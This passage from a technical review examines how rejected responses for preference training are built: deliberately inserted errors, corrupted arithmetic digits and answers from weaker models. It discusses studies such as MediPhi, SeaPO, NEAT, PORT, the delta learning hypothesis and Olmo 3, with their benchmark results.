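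Yang and colleagues wanted the two prompts to push the model in opposite directions on the quality that training should improve, but to be worded as similarly as possible otherwise, so that the responses wouldn't differ in unrelated ways. The usual alternative was to sample two responses from one prompt and have a model judge them. Those responses were often about equally good, and a weak judge's choice between them was mostly noise. Contrasting prompts produce responses that are easier to tell apart, with more accurate labels.

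Yang and colleagues trained a reward model on the pairs and then used reinforcement learning, so their results apply only loosely to DPO. One of their baselines was SFT on the good responses alone. When LLaMA-7B wrote the data, human raters found the model trained on both kinds of response clearly more helpful than the SFT model (5.73 against 3.27, on a scale where the two scores add up to 9), but saw almost no difference in harmlessness (4.51 against 4.49).

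### Twelve kinds of error in clinical data

MediPhi is a family of clinical language models with 3.8 billion parameters. Corbeil, Dada and colleagues (2025), in *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data*, built it from Microsoft's Phi-3.5 mini by training on medical text, followed by SFT and DPO. The SFT data came from MediFlow, a collection of 2.5 million instructions that GPT-4o wrote. Each instruction has several example inputs, such as part of a discharge summary, and a good output for each input. These outputs also serve as the chosen responses for DPO. The rejected ones came from the following procedure:

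1. GPT-4o mini scored the instructions from 1 to 4 on five criteria. Corbeil and colleagues kept about 85,000 with the highest quality scores, balanced across task types, document types and output formats.
2. They took three input-output pairs from each of the best 20,000 instructions, two from each of the next 25,000 and one from each of the last 40,000. These rounded figures would give 150,000 examples, somewhat more than the finished dataset contains.
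3. For each example they drew one of twelve error types at random. Five concern content: wrong facts, faulty logic, shallow reasoning, a misread task, or an answer that is only partly right. Three concern length and emphasis: too wordy, too brief, or uneven in detail. The other four are vagueness, poor style, bad grammar and misspellings.
4. GPT-4o received the instruction, the input, the good output and definitions of the error types. The prompt called it a "subtle flaw introducer" and asked for a response "marginally worse than the good output" that would still seem reasonable at first glance.
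5. The prompt, the good output and GPT-4o's flawed version became one training example. The dataset has 130,852 of these triplets.

Corbeil and colleagues describe no step that checks whether the flawed version contains the requested error or is worse than the original.

They trained for one epoch with β = 0.1 and tested the models on CLUE+, a set of twelve clinical tests. They also applied SFT and DPO to plain Phi-3.5 mini, without the medical training. The average scores were:

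| Stage | Phi-3.5 mini | MediPhi |
|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| After SFT | 42.2 | 43.0 |
| After DPO | 42.2 | 43.4 |

The final MediPhi model scores 6.9 points higher on average than the original Phi-3.5 mini, which is the 18.9% relative gain reported in the abstract. DPO contributed 0.4 of those points, and it did not raise the average when applied to plain Phi-3.5 mini.

On the individual tests, DPO raised eight of MediPhi's scores, lowered two and left two unchanged. The largest gains, 2.2 points each, were on MeDiSumCode, where the model gives the diagnosis codes that fit a discharge letter, and SDoH, where it lists a patient's social circumstances as labelled JSON objects. Both tests require structured output, so DPO may have made the model better at keeping to a format, but the scores don't separate format from content. The score on MEDEC, where the model has to find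 a medical error in a clinical text, fell from 35.0 to 34.4, even though training on inserted errors might be expected to help with that task.

Even the small average gain can't be credited to the rejected responses. Corbeil and colleagues didn't try other rejected responses with the same chosen ones, train the SFT model further on the chosen ones, or compare the twelve error types. They ran only clinical tests, not a general test of instruction following such as IFEval.

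### Blatant and subtle errors

The twelve error types would produce very different negatives. Take the prompt "Why does ice float on water? Answer in two sentences." A good response would be "Water takes up more room when it freezes, so ice is lighter than the same volume of water. That is why ice cubes float in a drink." Here are three possible negatives:

| Kind of error | Rejected response |
|---|---|
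| Absurd | Ice floats because it is afraid of the dark at the bottom. Whales push it back up whenever it sinks. |
| Subtly wrong | Water takes up less room when it freezes, so ice is lighter than the same volume of water. That is why ice cubes float in a drink. |
| Wrong only in style | The buoyancy of ice is attributable to the volumetric expansion that water undergoes upon solidification. Ice cubes consequently maintain a position at the surface of a beverage. |

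An absurd rejected response would teach the model very little, because the model would almost never write one. Lowering the probability of such an unlikely response may even do harm through the squeezing effect.

The subtly wrong response differs from the good one in a single word, so the comparison is mainly between "more" and "less". If the model sometimes gets this fact wrong, training on the pair corrects it. This may or may not also make the model more careful about other facts.

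The stylistic negative is accurate, and training against it would teach the model to prefer plain wording. That might raise the model's win rate with an LLM judge without making its answers more correct.

All three negatives have two sentences, as the prompt requires, so none of them would teach the model to follow that instruction. To teach that, a negative would have to break the instruction.

A reader can spot a blatant error without checking anything, but can find a subtle one only by comparing the response with the facts, the arithmetic or the prompt. Subtlety is different from severity, since one wrong digit is easy to miss and can ruin a whole solution, while a misspelt word is easy to see and usually harmless.

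### Choosing the error

Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SeaPO*, varied both the type and the severity of the errors. They used UltraFeedback and had the model in training edit its good responses to insert one of three kinds of error: a wrong fact or calculation, a flaw in the logic, or a hallucination, meaning invented content. Their main training method was KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from responses labelled good or bad and doesn't need pairs. They compared the result with the untrained model and with the same model after KTO on UltraFeedback's original responses. These are averages over seven scores for mathematics, reasoning, coding, knowledge and truthfulness:

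| Model | Before training | Original negatives | Negatives with inserted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.1 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.3 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 57.3 | 58.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.3 | 71.5 | 73.3 |

Two of the seven scores come from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and they affect the averages considerably. On Llama3-8B, those two scores rose by 18.8 and 14.3 points, while the average of the other five fell from 62.6 to 61.0. The gain on Qwen2.5-7B was broader, and the average of the other five rose from 69.7 to 72.0.

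Rao and colleagues also ran DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 64.8 with the original rejected responses and 69.4 with the edited ones. Because the comparison changes the rejected responses, it is much better evidence than MediPhi's that requested errors can matter. It doesn't answer the question about SFT, because the study has no model trained only on the good responses. The study also doesn't test instruction following.

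Most of the benefit came from asking for an error of any kind. Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.5 when the prompt named no error type, between 68.3 and 69.9 when it named a single type, and 70.2 with an equal mix of all three types.

Severity made more difference. Negatives with minor errors raised the average from 64.3 to 66.4, moderate ones to 67.4 and major ones to 68.5. Negatives that were almost entirely wrong left it at 64.4. Two judge models, told to ignore factual mistakes, also rated the quality of the responses. Qwen2.5-72B gave the responses with major errors 6.5 out of 10, close to its 6.9 for the original negatives, but gave the almost entirely wrong ones only 3.5. DeepSeek-V3 gave them 6.9, 7.1 and 4.7 respectively. The most useful negatives therefore contained many errors but still read like ordinary answers. Minor errors brought half the gain of major ones, which might help explain why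 MediPhi's "marginally worse" responses achieved so little, although the models and tests were different.

### Asking for bad answers during training

MediPhi and SeaPO use negatives that a model writes before training begins. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative-Prompt-Driven Alignment for Generative Language Model*, instead request them as training proceeds. Their method, NEAT, tells the current model to act as a "helpless and harmful chatbot" and to give misleading answers. Asked in this way whether hats keep you warmer in winter, a model replied, "Yeah, like ice cubes in the sun!" A reward model scores the new response and ranks it with the existing ones. The loss has three parts:

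$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} - b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ applies to the response with the highest reward. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}$ penalizes the model whenever a lower-scoring response has a higher average log-probability per token than a higher-scoring one. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}}$ is the SFT loss on the lowest-scoring response, and subtracting it makes that response less probable. The weights $a$ and $b$ balance the terms. The negated term has no lower limit, which is also the problem with flipping the sign of the SFT loss.

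Qiao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's collection of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The average reward was −4.96 after SFT, −4.05 after DPO, −3.91 after an older ranking method called RRHF, and −3.43 after NEAT. This measure favours NEAT over DPO because a reward model both guided NEAT's training and scored the results, while DPO learned from the existing pairs. As a separate check, Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared responses to a very small sample of 30 prompts and preferred NEAT on 20, preferred DPO on six, and judged four to be ties.

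Another variant, which also asked the model for especially good answers, raised the reward to −2.56 and beat plain NEAT in 27 of 30 comparisons. This was a larger improvement than NEAT had achieved over RRHF. NEAT also differs from DPO in its loss and in its use of fresh samples, so the experiment can't show how much the requested bad answers contributed.

### Changing digits at random

Errors can also be inserted without a language model. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) took worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and replaced the digits in each reasoning step with random ones. A step such as "3 × 12 = 36" might become "7 × 40 = 91". They repeated the replacement until the step differed from the original, and left out steps without digits. They trained the base model, Falcon2-11B, with SFT on the correct steps before applying DPO.

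| Test (accuracy in %) | Before training | After SFT | After DPO with random digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.66 | 55.43 | 58.91 |
| AQuA | 31.50 | 30.71 | 35.04 |
| ARC | 76.11 | 75.60 | 76.02 |
| LastLetterConcat | 16.67 | 17.34 | 18.67 |

AQuA contains algebra problems, ARC contains science questions, and LastLetterConcat contains tasks that involve joining the last letters of several words. DPO gained 3.5 points over SFT on GSM8K and 4.3 points on AQuA, which is 11 of 254 questions. Using three corrupted versions of each step raised the GSM8K score slightly, to 59.29. Lahlou and colleagues' other source of negatives, steps from weaker models, gave lower scores on GSM8K.

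This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of DPO than MediPhi's, but the DPO model still received more training than the SFT model.

### Can the model make the error?

Asking a model to write errors into rejected responses can help only if the model makes the requested error, the error makes the response worse, the model being trained makes similar errors, and learning to avoid them helps with new prompts. Each of these assumptions can fail.

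A model asked to add a specific error to a response may ignore the request or insert a different mistake. In the SeaPO experiments, Qwen2.5-72B acted as a judge and found the requested error in 43,577 to 47,069 edited responses, depending on the error type. If there was one edit for each of UltraFeedback's roughly 64,000 prompts, about three in ten edits lacked the error or the judge missed it. Small models are worse at the task. Training on errors from a 1.5-billion-parameter model raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score to 66.4, compared with 70.2 for errors Qwen2.5-7B wrote itself and 71.0 for errors from a 72-billion-parameter model.

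Strong models do better when the errors are precisely defined. In *FormalRx* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 inserted errors from a fixed list into formal statements of mathematics problems. Of about 56,000 statements that compiled, 52,521 passed a second model's check. Arithmetic errors are even easier to produce. In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (2024), Xu, Yu and colleagues had models change about ten tokens in each step of a correct solution. They argue that even small models almost always succeed because nearly any change to a number makes a step wrong. Failure to produce the error is therefore manageable if somebody checks the output.

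### Is the result worse?

A response is labeled as rejected because the model was asked to write a worse one, but the model may not have followed that instruction. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) raises this objection to contrastive prompting and has the model score both responses to address it. The label may also be wrong when the model does follow the instruction. For example, one of MediPhi's error types is "brief", and a reader may well prefer a brief version of a clinical answer to the original.

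Editing a good answer offers some protection against requested bad answers that turn out well, since most changes to a correct text make it worse. Scoring the answers can do harm when the judge is weak. Yang and colleagues relabelled their pairs with a language model, and when that model was LLaMA-7B, GPT-4 preferred the original method in 86.3% of comparisons on helpfulness. With LLaMA-30B, GPT-4 preferred relabelling in 52.7% of comparisons. Current judges are far more capable than LLaMA-30B, so there is now little reason to skip the check. NEAT uses the reward model's scores, so a requested bad answer that turns out well doesn't count as the worst one.

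An edit may also change more than the builder intended. Rao and colleagues noticed that inserting hallucinations often made responses shorter. *From Proof to Program* (2025) controlled for unintended changes by filtering the edits. It used GPT-4.1 to rewrite passages of good solutions so that they skipped reasoning and relied on the output of a code tool, then kept only rewrites with the same intermediate and final results as the originals. The two responses in each pair therefore reached the same correct answer and differed mainly in their reasoning.

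### Does the trained model make such errors?

Errors written on request can be ones that the model being trained is unlikely to produce. For example, GPT-4o can write a spelling mistake that a clinical model would never make. Errors can be implausible even when a model writes them for its own training. In one SeaPO example, the request for a hallucination turned an answer about atoms in Descartes' time into a claim that the world consists of "tiny invisible fairies".

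Developers can instead choose error types based on mistakes the model has already made. Xu and colleagues found that miscalculations, wrong substitutions and similar slips within a step made up about 75% of Qwen2-7B's errors on a mathematics benchmark, and they asked the model to insert errors of those types.

Inserted errors can be realistic. *Aegis* (2025) compared artificial and real failures in systems of several cooperating language models, using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The two kinds overlapped heavily, with a separation score of 0.11, where 1 would mean completely distinct groups. This test is coarse because texts on similar subjects tend to have similar embeddings. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) made a more exact comparison and found that, for multiplication problems, the inserted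 errors covered nearly all the mistakes the models made on their own.

Random digits are a partial exception to the assumption. Lahlou and colleagues write that a rejected step should ideally be almost correct or contain a mistake that a person or model might make, and "7 × 40 = 91" is neither. Their method still improved arithmetic, probably because the text around the digits stays the same, which concentrates the training signal on the numbers. Answers to prompts about clinical notes or writing style can go wrong in more places.

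### Does avoiding the error help elsewhere?

A model could learn to avoid one inserted mistake without becoming more accurate in general. The multiplication experiment supports this worry, since models trained on realistic errors still didn't learn to correct their own. But correcting a mistake is a different skill from avoiding it, so the experiment doesn't establish whether DPO has this problem.

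Xu and colleagues have the best evidence of a wider benefit. They combined edited steps with ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, and added an SFT term to limit likelihood displacement. On Qwen2-7B, the combination reduced wrong substitutions and omitted terms in new problems, while DPO on the ordinary pairs alone did not. Although the training data were mathematical, accuracy on the coding test HumanEval rose from 43.9 to 47.5, while ordinary DPO reached 45.1. The method also outperformed SFT on the same chosen solutions in most benchmarks, especially outside mathematics.

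Steps edited to contain errors helped most when added to ordinary pairs. On the MATH benchmark, Qwen2-7B scored 52.2 before training, 58.1 with edited steps alone, 58.2 with ordinary pairs alone and 59.9 with both. Naming particular errors in the prompt made little difference, since a prompt that simply asked for an error gave 59.7.

These gains come from tasks with right or wrong answers. They make it plausible that a model could learn to avoid breaking instructions in the same way, but neither Xu and colleagues nor Lahlou and colleagues tested whether their models got better at keeping to a word limit or a required format.

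## Answers from a weaker model

Small language models make mistakes without instructions to do so, so a developer can send the same prompt to two models and use the larger model's answer as the chosen response and the smaller model's as the rejected one. The developer doesn't need a judge because model size serves as the quality label.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) includes a pair made this way. Dani brings 30 cupcakes to a class of 27 students, herself included, with a teacher and an aide. Three students are ill, and everyone present gets one cupcake. Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct counts 26 people and correctly answers that 4 cupcakes are left. The 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family sets out much the same calculation but leaves out the two adults and answers 6. Nobody had to devise or define this error, and a somewhat better model might make the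 same kind of mistake.

The method dates to 2023, when Canwen Xu, Rosset and colleagues proposed building preference pairs automatically. They collected answers from InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and ranked them by the strength of the model that wrote them. DPO on such pairs kept improving a model after further SFT had stopped helping. However, a weak model is not always the best source of errors. In PORT, random digits led to higher GSM8K scores than a weak model's errors did.

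Canwen Xu and colleagues took their best answers from GPT-4, which was far stronger than the models they trained, so part of the improvement could have come from imitating a better model. Geng and colleagues removed that possibility by using chosen responses that were no better than what the trained model could already write.

### The delta learning hypothesis

Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, by whatever measure the developer cares about. The "delta" is the quality gap between the chosen and the rejected response. According to the delta learning hypothesis, there are natural preference pairs with $\mu(x,y_c) > \mu(x,y_r)$ for which two conditions hold:

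- The chosen response is no better than the model's current ability, so SFT on it harms the model or at best does nothing.
- Preference training on the pair makes the model better than the chosen response.

This only asserts that such pairs exist. It doesn't imply that every pair with a quality gap will help.

The idea came from a pilot experiment. Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, then trained two Llama models on the rest. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the IFEval score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 78.2 to 59.9, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 81.1. For the 3B model, SFT lowered the score from 76.5 to 68.0, and DPO left it almost unchanged at 76.2.

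### Three bold sections over two

Quality was hard to measure in the pilot, so Geng and colleagues next used something a program can count, the number of bold section headings in a response. They added "Include bolded sections in your response" to 16,384 prompts and had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write responses with an exact number of bold sections, which they checked automatically. They then trained the same model on these responses. Before training, it produced 5.9 bold sections on average.

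| Training | Chosen | Rejected | Sections afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | none | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | none | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | none | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with three sections lowered the number of sections the model wrote towards three. DPO that preferred three sections over two raised the number far above any in the data. In the controls, shown in the last two rows, reversing the labels reversed the effect, and pairs with equal numbers of sections had almost no effect. The increase therefore came from the difference between the responses, not from DPO itself.

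The model had learned to add more bold sections, but not when to stop. In one published output, it put nearly every word in bold. This technically obeys the prompt, which set no upper limit, but it would be useless to a reader. Many real instructions ask for an exact number, such as two bullet points, and a model that has learned only "more" or "fewer" would overshoot it.

### A model's own answers over a smaller model's

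The next experiment used general quality instead of the count. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 prompts, always taking its most probable next token, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the same prompts. The 8B model then trained on pairs with its own response as chosen and the 3B model's as rejected, so no chosen response was better than what it already produced.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | IFEval | Average of eight tests |
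|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 63.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | 76.3 | 62.7 |
| DPO, own answers over the 3B model's | 80.0 | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers over its own | 78.6 | 63.2 |

DPO with the correct labels beat SFT by 3.7 points on IFEval. Both runs used the same chosen responses, so the difference must come from the rejected responses or the DPO loss. Reversing the labels helps to separate these two causes. Compared with the correct labels, it lowered the average score by 1.1 points and the IFEval score by 1.4 points. But the reversed run still scored slightly above the untrained model on IFEval, so the 1.8-point gain from the correct labels does not depend entirely on which response was better. These differences are small for a test with 541 prompts. However, Geng and colleagues chose the training settings by GSM8K accuracy alone, so they did not select the runs for high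 IFEval scores.

### Training an 8B model on answers from a 3B model

Geng and colleagues then tried the method on a complete training recipe, Tülu 3. The original preference data came from large models, and GPT-4o scored the responses at a cost of about $10,000. The new version kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but one small model wrote all the chosen responses and the next smaller model in the same family wrote all the rejected ones, giving 264,806 pairs. When a 3B model wrote the chosen responses, generating the data took about 6% of the original computation.

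They built three such datasets. The table also gives the IFEval score of the model that wrote the chosen responses:

| Preference data | IFEval of chosen model | IFEval after DPO | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | – | 71.3 | 12.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 44.2 | 72.5 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 76.5 | 75.0 | 24.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 64.0 | 78.6 | 36.1 | 63.4 |
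| Original Tülu 3 data | several models | 80.4 | 32.8 | 63.0 |

(Geng and colleagues re-ran the tests themselves, so the Tülu 3 scores differ a little from those quoted earlier.)

The fourth row shows the most important result for instruction following. Qwen 2.5 3B scores only 64.0 on IFEval, yet training on its answers raised a stronger model's score from 71.3 to 78.6. Imitation can't easily explain that gain. The original data still did better on IFEval by 1.8 points, but the small models' data did better on AlpacaEval 2, and the two datasets were about equal on the average of all tests.

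Training on the best dataset also raised the IFEval score of a different starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 66.5 to 71.5. Training on that model's original preference data gave 72.3.

These results took careful tuning. Geng and colleagues tried several learning rates, values of β and dataset sizes for each dataset, and for their best configuration they also ran five random seeds and reported the best one, as the Tülu 3 developers had done. A lead of 0.4 on the average is too small to count for much after that. They also used a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response in tokens:

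$$m = \beta\left(\frac{h_\theta(x,y_c)}{|y_c|} - \frac{h_\theta(x,y_r)}{|y_r|}\right)$$

Their β of 5 or 10 is not comparable to the usual 0.1, because their loss divides the log-ratio by the response's length. For a response of 700 tokens, β = 5 multiplies the total log-ratio by only about 0.007.

### Size as a label

The larger model doesn't always write the better answer. GPT-4o preferred the Qwen 3B response to the 1.5B response in 80.5% of pairs. When Geng and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's labels instead of labels based on model size, IFEval rose from 78.6 to 79.5 and the average fell from 63.4 to 62.9. Paying for a judge therefore made little difference, even though it reversed about one label in five.

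A model that is better on average can still be worse in one respect. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to talk into harmful answers than Qwen 2.5 1.5B, scoring 57.6 for resistance to such attacks against 71.1 for the smaller model. After DPO with the 3B model's answers as chosen and the 1.5B model's as rejected, the resistance score of Tülu-3-8B-SFT fell from 90.1 to 74.7. With the original Tülu 3 data, it fell only to 79.1. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model learned the 3B model's lower resistance from the pairs. The same could happen with any instruction that a small model follows better than a large one, such as a request for a short answer, so a developer who cares about a particular behaviour should first compare the two generators on it.

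The content of the pairs also depends partly on chance. Geng and colleagues looked through the Qwen pairs and found no single respect in which the 3B model was always better. Sometimes it was correct where the smaller model was wrong, sometimes it gave more detail, and sometimes it showed its reasoning where the smaller model gave only a result. None of these differences is specifically about following the prompt.

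### How large the gap should be

Geng and colleagues used seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and built datasets from 100,000 prompts for all 21 pairings of a larger model with a smaller one. To measure the gap in quality between the models, they had GPT-4o score 10,000 responses from each on a scale from 1 to 5. The average test score after DPO rose with the gap up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fitted the same curve. Pairs with chosen responses from the 1.5B model fell below the curve, probably because that model is so much weaker than Tülu-3-8B-SFT.

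Two datasets made the model worse than it was before training. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen responses; the 32B model wrote the rejected ones in one dataset, and the 14B model did in the other. Both datasets caused likelihood displacement, and the rejected responses lost probability too. Geng and colleagues suggest that this loss of probability is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the trained model's own, since training then makes good behaviour less likely. The chosen and rejected responses may also have been too similar, which Razin and colleagues found to cause displacement. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, but either way the model that writes the rejected responses should not be too strong.

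On the same datasets, SFT on the chosen responses helped only when they came from a Qwen model stronger than Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and it helped more the stronger that model was. DPO helped even with weaker chosen responses, and its gains levelled off once they were about as good as the trained model's own. DPO on the 3B model's answers brought a larger gain than SFT on the 72B model's. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already been through SFT on strong data, which may have left less for further SFT to add. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the quality of the chosen response mattered most.

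### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove that a logistic regression model can learn from two models that are both worse than itself. Logistic regression is a simple classifier that sorts inputs into two classes by which side of a plane they fall on.

A direction describes each classifier, and one direction, the truth, sorts every input correctly. The closer a classifier's direction is to the truth, the more accurate it is. The student trains to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a weaker teacher. On average, each training step adds the stronger teacher's direction to the student's and subtracts the weaker teacher's. Both teachers may point well away from the truth, but the stronger one points further towards it, so their difference has a component in the right direction. The difference also contains the teachers' errors, which might reinforce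 the student's own. The student improves if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle \;>\; 0$$

Here $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher match the truth, with 1 for a perfect match. The vectors $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ are their errors, the parts of their directions unrelated to the truth. The first term is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches a perfect match. The second term is the harm done when the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's error.

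A small example with three dimensions shows how the student can improve or get worse. The truth is (1, 0, 0), and the student is (0.8, 0.6, 0), which classifies 79.5% of inputs correctly. The teachers are (0.6, 0, 0.8), with 70.5% accuracy, and (0.4, 0, 0.92), with 63.1%. Subtracting the weaker teacher from the stronger one gives (0.2, 0, −0.12). Adding this difference to the student gives (1.0, 0.6, −0.12), which is 82.5% accurate, better than the original student and far better than either teacher. If the stronger teacher is instead (0.6, 0.8, 0), its error is in the same dimension as the student's. Its accuracy is still 70.5%, but the same procedure moves the student to (1.0, 1.4, −0.92) and lowers the student's accuracy to 67.1%.

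The proof works because such coincidences are rare in high dimensions, where two random errors are almost always nearly perpendicular. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs help when there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Training must also stop before the student picks up too many of the teachers' errors.

Language models have far more parameters than that, but their errors aren't random. Models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes, and the proof guarantees nothing when the stronger teacher shares the student's faults. The proof also uses a simpler loss than DPO. It explains how delta learning can work, but it doesn't predict which pairs of language models will succeed.

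### When the rejected answer is correct

The cupcake pair suggests that the model learns to prefer right answers to wrong ones. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on reasoning tasks, using Nemotron-8B, an open reasoning model, trained on mathematics problems. The paper distinguished the generator-level gap, which is the difference in ability between the two models that write the responses, from the sample-level gap, which is the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair.

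They first confirmed that answers from weaker models could improve Nemotron-8B. They used s1-7B and s1-3B, two weaker models from another family of reasoning models. SFT on s1-7B's answers lowered Nemotron-8B's scores, but DPO with s1-7B's answers as chosen and s1-3B's as rejected raised them. DPO on correct and incorrect solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, produced a similar gain.

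A further experiment used solutions to the same 3,500 problems from a single model, Nemotron-4B. Its four datasets covered every combination of correct and incorrect answers as the preferred and rejected responses. All four, including the one that marked incorrect answers as better than correct ones, raised the trained model's accuracy in mathematics, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. The dataset with correct answers preferred over incorrect ones worked best, and the one with only incorrect answers worked worst.

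A rejected response evidently doesn't need a wrong final answer to be useful. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning, which can differ between two solutions with the same answer. A solution can reach the correct number through confused reasoning, or reason clearly and still get the last multiplication wrong.

One model wrote all the responses, so the chosen answers did not come from a better source than the rejected ones. If DPO helps regardless of which answer is ranked higher, some of the gain may come simply from training on mathematical solutions and have little to do with preferences. Geng and colleagues' results are evidence against this explanation, since reversing the labels wiped out the average gain. The four results here also lie within 1.1 points of each other, so they are weak evidence for any explanation. On science and engineering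 questions, the datasets with incorrect rejected answers did slightly better (57.3% and 57.1%) than those with correct ones (56.7% and 56.6%), so wrong answers may still make somewhat better negatives.

The other experiments fit the explanation based on reasoning quality better. Lee and colleagues used s1-3B for all the rejected responses and generated the chosen ones with increasingly strong models. Mathematics scores barely changed, but scores in science and coding, which the training data did not cover, rose steadily. A judge model rated each solution from 1 to 5 on five aspects of its reasoning. The average gap between chosen and rejected responses in step coherence, meaning how well each step follows from the one before, grew from 0.96 with s1-7B to 2.0 with s1-32B.

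Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in the judge's ratings gave about the same results as training on all 16,500, and step coherence was the most reliable criterion for choosing pairs. Lee and colleagues did not test instruction following, but a developer who wants to improve it could try keeping only the pairs in which the larger model obeyed the prompt and the smaller one did not.

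### The method at scale in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report from the Allen Institute for AI on a later family of open models, describes the largest documented use of the method. The family includes Think models, which reason at length before answering, and Instruct models, which answer directly. For both, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The Think dataset has 200,000 prompts and consists entirely of such pairs. Few open reasoning models existed at the time, so the developers couldn't easily gather the varied pool of models that a judge needs. They filtered only the chosen responses, because they thought a faulty rejected response might provide a useful contrast.

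They also compared DPO with SFT on the same chosen responses, starting from a development version of the 7B Think model:

| Model | IFEval | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (chosen) | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | 62.3 | 35.1 |
| Olmo 7B before this stage | 79.7 | 70.3 |
| After more SFT on the chosen responses | 76.0 | 64.5 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 75.2 | 72.9 |

More SFT lowered all ten scores, while DPO raised the average by 2.6 points. The developers suspect that more SFT hurt because the model had already seen better examples during its first round. The average strongly supports using rejected responses, but the IFEval result does not, because DPO lowered that score by 4.5 points, to slightly below the score after more SFT.

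The experiments for the Instruct models had a similar result. The developers compared several sources of preference pairs, again on a 7B development model:

| Preference data | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 23.8 | 51.9 |
| Older dataset from OLMo 2 | 84.5 | 35.2 | 55.5 |
| New models' responses, ranked by a GPT judge | 80.8 | 47.5 | 55.4 |
| The same, always including weak models | 81.9 | 44.4 | 56.3 |
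| The same, always rejecting the worst response | 82.3 | 47.0 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 78.6 | 46.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 pairs and judged pairs together | 83.0 | 49.8 | 60.4 |

The third row shows a failed attempt to modernize the older dataset. The developers believe the new models were all so good that the two responses in a pair hardly differed. Adding weaker models and picking the worst response as the rejected one raised both the average and the IFEval score. This agrees with the plateau experiment, in which pairs of responses from two strong models hurt performance.

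Training on the Qwen3 pairs alone nearly doubled the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, where judges compare answers, but lowered its score on IFEval, which tests whether it follows checkable instructions, by 4.6 points. The Olmo developers found that repeated runs of one model on IFEval typically vary by about 0.9 points, so this drop is unlikely to be chance.

This is the opposite of what happened with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, where pairs from small Qwen models raised IFEval by 7.3 points. A likely reason is that the Olmo models already scored about 80 or above before DPO, and their SFT data contained hundreds of thousands of examples with precise constraints. For the Think models, programs had checked that the responses satisfied these constraints. Nobody checked the Qwen3 responses in this way, so DPO may have moved the model away from habits it learned from careful SFT. A smaller difference between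 the generators can't be the reason, because Qwen3 32B beats Qwen3 0.6B by 25 points on IFEval, compared with 20 points between the two models in Geng and colleagues' best dataset.

The released models show the same split. DPO lowered IFEval by 2.0 points for the 7B Think model and by between 1.4 and 3.3 points for the 32B one, for which the technical report gives two sets of figures. Their IFBench scores also fell. The Instruct models, which also trained on judged pairs, changed by no more than half a point on IFEval and gained 1.9 and 6.6 points on IFBench. Reinforcement learning with automatic constraint checks later raised the 7B Think model to 88.2 on IFEval. In a separate comparison, starting that stage from the SFT model or the DPO model made little difference to IFEval (82.8 and 82.3).

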